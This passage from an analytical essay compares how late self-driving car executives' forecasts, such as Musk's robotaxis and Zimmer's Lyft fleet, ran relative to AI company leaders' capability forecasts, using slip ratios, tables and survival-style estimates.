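Musk's promise of a million robotaxis was the boldest. He told investors he was "very confident" about having robotaxis the following year, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk predicts Tesla will have "robotaxis" on the road next year* (2019). Owners would send their cars out to pick up passengers, and Tesla would keep 25 to 30 percent of the fares. Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day* quotes him as promising more than a million of them "next year for sure". Brooks and the investor Kai-Fu Lee jokingly promised to eat every such taxi on the road on 31 December 2020. Tesla had no robotaxis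 on the road on that date or a year later. By 21 October 2026, Texas, where most of Tesla's driverless service runs, had authorised 811 of its cars to drive without a person.

In *Lyft Co-Founder*, Zimmer wrote that "within five years a fully autonomous fleet of cars" would provide most Lyft rides in the country. The idea didn't look far-fetched, because Lyft's rival Uber already had autonomous cars on the road in Pittsburgh, as Consumerist's *Lyft Exec* (2016) pointed out that week. Keenable counts the claim as missed, and human drivers still provide most of Lyft's rides. But Zimmer was right about the kind of service that would succeed. He argued that private owners wouldn't want to rent their cars to strangers and that passengers would prefer a well-kept company fleet, and Waymo's business works much like that.

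In the same essay, Lyft's president predicted that private car ownership would all but end in major American cities by 2025 (Kokalitcheva, 2016, *Lyft’s President Says Car Ownership Will ‘All But End’ in U.S. Cities*). The prediction's lead time of about nine years is too long for this comparison.

### How the promises changed

Executives often replaced a missed date with a new one. By February 2018, Tesla had missed its first deadline for the coast-to-coast drive, and Musk told investors that the company could probably do it in three months, or six at most. Tesla postponed the drive because the software wasn't ready for all of its cars, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Tesla to Launch Cross-Country Road Trip in Self Driving Car*. Musk gradually dropped the drive from his forecasts, but he kept predicting full self-driving "this year" or "next year" almost every year.

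People outside Tesla eventually made the trip. *Tesla FSD Just Drove From L.A. to NYC With Zero Help* (Tesla North, 2026) reports that the journalist Alex Roy and his team travelled 3,081 miles from Los Angeles to New York in January 2026, in 58 hours and 22 minutes, with Tesla's software doing all the driving. A few weeks earlier a Tesla owner, David Moss, had reported a 2,732-mile crossing from Los Angeles to Myrtle Beach, South Carolina. CleanTechnica (2026) says that this only "sort of" fulfilled the promise, and The Drive points out that Moss took a different route, which avoided the north-east in winter.

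Roy's trip satisfies a lenient reading of Musk's claim, with a slip ratio of 7.7. But Tesla had promised a demonstration of full autonomy, and its software still legally required a person to supervise it. One clean trip also shows much less than a service that can do without the person. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported figures from drivers that put the latest version of the software at 724 highway miles per critical intervention, up from 85 in earlier versions. If interventions come at random at that rate, the chance of crossing the country without one is:

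e^(−3,081 ÷ 724) ≈ 1.4 percent

At that level, about one attempt in 70 would succeed, so a determined owner could eventually have produced a perfect trip. But a fleet of 1,000 taxis each driving 100 miles a day would need about 138 critical interventions every day. Roy used a later and presumably better version, so his odds were higher, but a good demonstration is still very far from a working taxi service.

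Definitions also became easier to meet. In 2016 a self-driving car meant one that its owner could tell where to go, with nobody ready to take over. It now usually means a taxi that operates in a mapped area of a city, with remote staff who can help it. Companies didn't agree on a definition even when the predictions were at their height. Quartz's *A timeline of when self-driving cars will be on the road* lists Musk's plan for a coast-to-coast drive alongside Toyota's plan for 2020, which covered only getting on and off highways and changing lanes. It also quotes Chris Urmson, who had led Google's project, as saying "honestly, it's a bit of both" about whether people would wait three years or 30.

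Remote help matters most when something unusual happens. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars drove through more than 7,000 dark traffic signals but sometimes asked staff to confirm that it was safe. The requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions across the city. The companies don't publish how often their cars ask for help. Brooks says the common belief is that they ask every few miles.

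According to Fortune (2025), Musk had promised unsupervised driving in Austin by June 2025. Tesla launched its service there on 22 June with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. It didn't begin carrying passengers without a monitor until January 2026, which gives a slip ratio of 2.4 because the promise was specifically for unsupervised driving. If the June launch counted as keeping the promise, the ratio would be 0.9.

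Several executives predicted self-driving technology that another company ended up delivering. General Motors' robotaxi business, Cruise, was the first to offer a regular service in the centre of a major American city. It suspended operations in late 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors closed it in December 2024. Waymo had started running driverless taxis in Chandler, Arizona, in 2019. If those taxis count, the predictions by Holman, Nair and Jungwirth all came true by their deadlines, though none of their companies had built the cars. Brooks doesn't count the Chandler service because staff watched it constantly and it gave very few rides.

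Waymo's recent record suggests that self-driving executives are not always late. The company opened in Austin and Atlanta in 2025, as promised, then said it would add five American cities in 2026 to reach ten. In October 2026 the chief executive of its parent company said Waymo was operating in 15. These dates are partly promises rather than predictions, since Waymo decides where to open, but meeting them also depends on the cars working.

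Some of Brooks's sceptical claims also now look wrong. On 1 January 2026 he wrote that Tesla was not on a path to a real service. Tesla began its first rides without a monitor later that month, and by November it was running driverless cars in eight metropolitan areas, though mostly in small parts of them. In 2018 he had said that no driverless taxi would pick people up and drop them off wherever they liked in a major city before 2032. He now concedes that Waymo's San Francisco service looks and feels like one that does, but objects that it relies on people behind the scenes. His dates are good evidence that the executives' predictions were too early, but his definition is strict, so he counts those predictions as unfulfilled for longer than most passengers would.

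### The two records side by side

The joint table gives each claim a strict slip ratio, based on the most demanding reading of its words, and a lenient one, based on the easiest reasonable reading. These categories differ from the earlier broad and narrow readings. The broad reading of Amodei's claim about code covers all the world's software. It is stricter than the narrow reading but can't be settled, so the strict column uses lines of code merged at Anthropic.

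| Field | Claim | Lead time in months | Strict ratio | Lenient ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving | Musk: unsupervised in Austin | 5 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Self-driving | Waymo: two more cities | 12 | At most 1 | At most 1 |
| Self-driving | Musk: coast to coast | 14 | At least 8.4 | 7.7 |
| Self-driving | Musk: a million robotaxis | 20 | At least 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Self-driving | nuTonomy: Singapore taxis | 28 | At least 4.0 | At least 4.0 |
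| Self-driving | Delphi and Mobileye: a system for many cars | 40 | At least 2.8 | At least 2.8 |
| Self-driving | Jungwirth: cars on the market | 44 | At least 2.6 | At most 1 |
| Self-driving | Holman: cars on the road | 56 | At least 2.1 | At most 0.8 |
| Self-driving | Nair: cars on the market | 58 | At least 2.0 | At most 0.8 |
| Self-driving | Zimmer: most Lyft rides | 60 | At least 2.0 | At least 2.0 |
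| AI | Amodei: 90 percent of code | 6 | 2.4 to 3.1 | About 1.2 or less |
| AI | Altman: best competitive programmer | 11 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| AI | Altman: research intern | 11 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| AI | Amodei: 90 percent on SWE-bench Verified | 12 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| AI | Amodei: essentially all code | 12 | At least 1.7 | 1.5 |
| AI | Altman: agents join the workforce | 12 | At least 1.9 | At most 0.9 |
| AI | Zuckerberg: a mid-level engineer | 12 | At least 1.9 | Unsettled |
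| AI | Clinton: AI employees | 12 | At least 1.6 | Unsettled |
| AI | Hassabis: first drug trial | At most 12 | At least 1.9 | At least 1.9 |
| AI | OpenAI: very small discoveries | 14 | At most 0.9 | At most 0.9 |
| AI | Altman: novel insights | 19 | Open | At most 0.9 |
| AI | Musk: smarter than any one human | 21 | At least 1.5 | Perhaps 1 or less |
| AI | Suleyman: $100,000 into $1 million | 24 | At least 1.7 | At least 1.7 |
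| AI | Amodei: like an educated person | 36 | At most 0.8 | At most 0.8 |
| AI | Altman: legal documents and medical advice | 60 | At least 1.1 | At most 0.6 |

The table leaves out launch dates for models, which companies largely control, and Amodei's warning about biological weapons, which the evidence neither confirms nor refutes on any reading. The lenient figure for Musk's robotaxis doesn't require a million cars and counts the first few Teslas that carried passengers without a safety monitor. Altman's forecast of novel insights is still undecided on the strict reading because a system might still make a discovery without an expert's guidance before the end of the year.

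On the strict readings, the median ratio is at least 2.5 for the ten self-driving claims and at least 1.6 for the 14 AI claims. This comparison is unfair to the car executives because an unmet claim's minimum ratio grows every day, and their deadlines passed years ago. Altman's claim that agents would join the workforce had a one-year deadline and is less than two years old, so its ratio can't have reached 2 yet.

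The share of claims still unmet at twice their lead time has the same problem. For self-driving, it is nine out of ten. For AI, it is between one and nine out of 14. Only Amodei's claim about 90 percent of code is known to have taken at least twice its lead time. Five others came true sooner, and the remaining eight are unmet but have not yet reached twice their lead time.

Statisticians narrow such a range with the Kaplan–Meier method, which measures each success against only the claims that people have watched long enough. Eleven of the 14 AI claims, or 79 percent, were unmet at their deadlines. Two of those are too recent to have reached a ratio of 1.6. Of the other nine, two came true at about that point, which leaves:

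79 percent × 7 ÷ 9 ≈ 61 percent

On these readings, no other AI claim came true before twice its lead time had passed, so an estimated 61 percent of the claims would still be unmet at that point, compared with 90 percent for self-driving. The method assumes that the most recent claims will do about as well as the older ones. AI might improve fast enough to make that assumption too pessimistic, or the recent claims might be harder to meet, since several require an agent to do a whole job.

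A simpler way to treat both industries alike is to count the claims that came true within 18 months of their deadlines. At least six of the 14 AI claims did, and most of the other AI claims haven't used up their 18 months yet. Two of the ten self-driving claims also came true in that time. They were Waymo's new cities and Tesla's rides in Austin, both promised around the start of 2025. None of the other eight, made between 2016 and 2019, came true in time.

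That split suggests that a forecast's accuracy depends more on when it is made than on the industry. In 2016 no company had a driverless taxi service, so the executives were predicting when a breakthrough would come. By 2025 Waymo had a working service and only had to expand it. Similarly, scores on SWE-bench Verified had been rising for months when Amodei made his forecast about them.

The AI claims divide in a similar way. Five are about test scores, contests, code or discoveries, and four of those have come true on a strict reading. Six require AI to do a job or finish a long process without people making up for its faults: those about agents, a mid-level engineer, AI employees, legal and medical advice, Suleyman's business and Hassabis's drug trial. None of the six has come true on a strict reading, so this group's record so far looks much like that of the self-driving predictions. OpenAI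 says it met its deadline for an AI research intern, but the intern often needs help and works under human direction.

### Does the difference survive?

Musk appears on both sides of the comparison and made three of the ten self-driving claims, which could affect the results. The results could also depend on how the claims are interpreted or how far ahead the speakers were predicting. The next table repeats the comparison with each of these changed.

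| Version | Median, self-driving | Median, AI | Unmet at twice the lead time, self-driving | Unmet at twice the lead time, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict readings | At least 2.5 | At least 1.6 | 9 of 10 | 1 to 9 of 14 |
| Strict, without Musk | At least 2.1 | At least 1.6 | 6 of 7 | 1 to 8 of 13 |
| Lenient readings | About 1.5 | About 0.9 | 5 of 10 | 0 to 2 of 13 |
| Strict, lead times of two years or less | At least 3.4 | At least 1.7 | 3 of 4 | 1 to 8 of 12 |
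| Lenient, without Musk | About 1.0 | About 0.9 | 3 of 7 | 0 to 2 of 12 |

Leaving out Musk narrows the gap between the self-driving and AI medians but doesn't close it. The self-driving median falls from at least 2.5 to at least 2.1, while the AI median hardly changes because he made only one of the AI claims. The other executives' self-driving predictions from 2016 were also badly late, though Musk made the three self-driving claims that readers are most likely to remember.

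Both industries' records improve under lenient readings, with the typical AI claim and half of the self-driving claims coming true on time. The AI figure overstates the leaders' accuracy, though, because it relies on Amodei's word about code that nobody has measured, and counts a few programmers as a workforce and exam questions as a test of being smarter than any human. It also excludes Zuckerberg's and Clinton's claims, which can't be settled on their most lenient readings.

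If both changes apply together, the medians are almost equal, at about 1.0 and 0.9. The worst cases still differ. Even on the easiest reading, three of the seven self-driving claims were unmet at twice their lead time, while at most two of the 12 AI claims can turn out that late. One of those two, Hassabis's claim about a trial, will pass twice its lead time by the end of December if no patient has received a drug. The evidence that AI company leaders are typically more punctual therefore depends on judging both industries strictly or on including Musk.

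The third test is about lead times. Amodei's claim about 90 percent of code has a ratio of 2.4 to 3.1, worse than Zimmer's minimum of 2.0, but it was only about nine to 13 months late, whereas Zimmer's is more than five years late. Most AI claims in the table were for about a year ahead, while six of the ten self-driving claims were for more than two years ahead.

Limiting both sets to claims with lead times of two years or less widens the gap, but it leaves only four self-driving claims. Musk made three of them, and the fourth, Waymo's, was on time. Among the longer claims, none of the six about self-driving came true on the strict reading, compared with one of the two about AI. The data therefore can't separate the effect of a short lead time from the effect of Musk. They do rule out the possibility that the AI leaders look better only because they chose near dates, since a given delay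 generally produces a higher ratio when the predicted date is near.

### Dates that the same speaker moved

At a slip rate of 1, a repeated deadline never gets any closer. General Motors provides the longest series. Brooks cites the historian Peter Norton's book *Autonorama*, which records that the company promised autonomous vehicles by 1960 at the 1939 World's Fair in New York. It promised them again at the fair of 1964, and in 2010, with a Chinese partner, it promised them by 2030. From the first date to the last, the rate is:

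slip rate = (2030 − 1960) ÷ (2010 − 1939) = 70 ÷ 71 ≈ 0.99

After 71 years, the company's predicted date was 20 years away instead of 21. Different managers made these promises about somewhat different vehicles, and the last deadline has not yet passed, so the comparison is better evidence of the company's habit than of any one person's judgement.

In spring 2017, Musk said he thought people would be able to sleep in a moving Tesla in about two years. In April 2025 he said, in nearly the same words, that he was confident they could do so in many American cities by the end of that year. Over those 95 months, the deadline moved back about 79 months, a slip rate of 0.83. His date for AI smarter than any human has slipped at the same rate since April 2024, and the launch date for Grok 5 has slipped at a rate of 0.88.

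The other AI series are too short to support firm conclusions. Hassabis's date for a first drug trial moved at a rate of at least 0.95, but he has changed it only once. Anthropic's official date for powerful AI was early 2027. Amodei's later guess implies a rate of 1.8, although the deadline he gave in his own name has barely moved. On this measure, AI company leaders do no better than the car executives.

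Slip rates exaggerate lateness in both industries because speakers usually set a new date only after missing or doubting the old one. Claims that come true nearly on time therefore rarely produce a slip rate. Amodei, for example, had no reason to announce a new date for 90 percent on SWE-bench Verified once a model had reached it. Slip rates can help identify people who keep postponing, as Musk does, but not how common such people are.

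A single revision is also a poor guide to the final delay. When Musk moved the coast-to-coast drive from the end of 2017 to August 2018, the slip rate was about 0.46. If the date had kept slipping at that rate, the slip ratio would have been 1.9. The actual ratio was 7.7, even on the lenient reading. The first revised date understated the remaining work as badly as the original had, so a modest revision to an AI deadline should offer little reassurance.

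### How much 24 claims can show

The strict comparison covers ten self-driving claims and 14 AI claims. Two of the self-driving claims and six of the AI claims came true within 18 months of their deadlines. Chance alone could produce a difference this large. If the eight successes fell at random among the 24 claims, self-driving would get two or fewer about 23 percent of the time.

Even that calculation treats the claims as independent. They aren't, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent claims would. The five from 2016 all depended on whether companies could soon build a car that needed no driver. Several of the AI claims depended on whether agents would become reliable in 2025, and Amodei and Altman together made eight of the 14.

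Neither set of predictions is a random sample. Driverless Future collected dates from news reports, and the AI claims also reached the public mostly through reporters and popular podcasts, so both sets probably look worse than the full records would. Nobody knows whether this selection affects one set more than the other, and a modest difference in which predictions reporters chose to cover could account for the gap between the medians.

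AI company leaders' predicted dates have not always kept slipping as the early robotaxi dates did. Models passed 90 percent on SWE-bench Verified, beat the best programmers in contests and wrote more than 90 percent of the code at Anthropic, all within about 13 months of the dates given. There are too few cases to conclude that the leaders are typically late by any particular factor, or that their claims about whole jobs will come true sooner than the robotaxi executives' claims did.

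The comparison will improve with time, even without new predictions. Altman's claim about agents, Zuckerberg's about engineers and Hassabis's about a drug trial are still unmet after 1.9 times their lead time. If all three remain unmet at the end of December 2026, they will have passed twice their lead time, and the number of AI claims known to have taken that long will rise from one to four out of 14.
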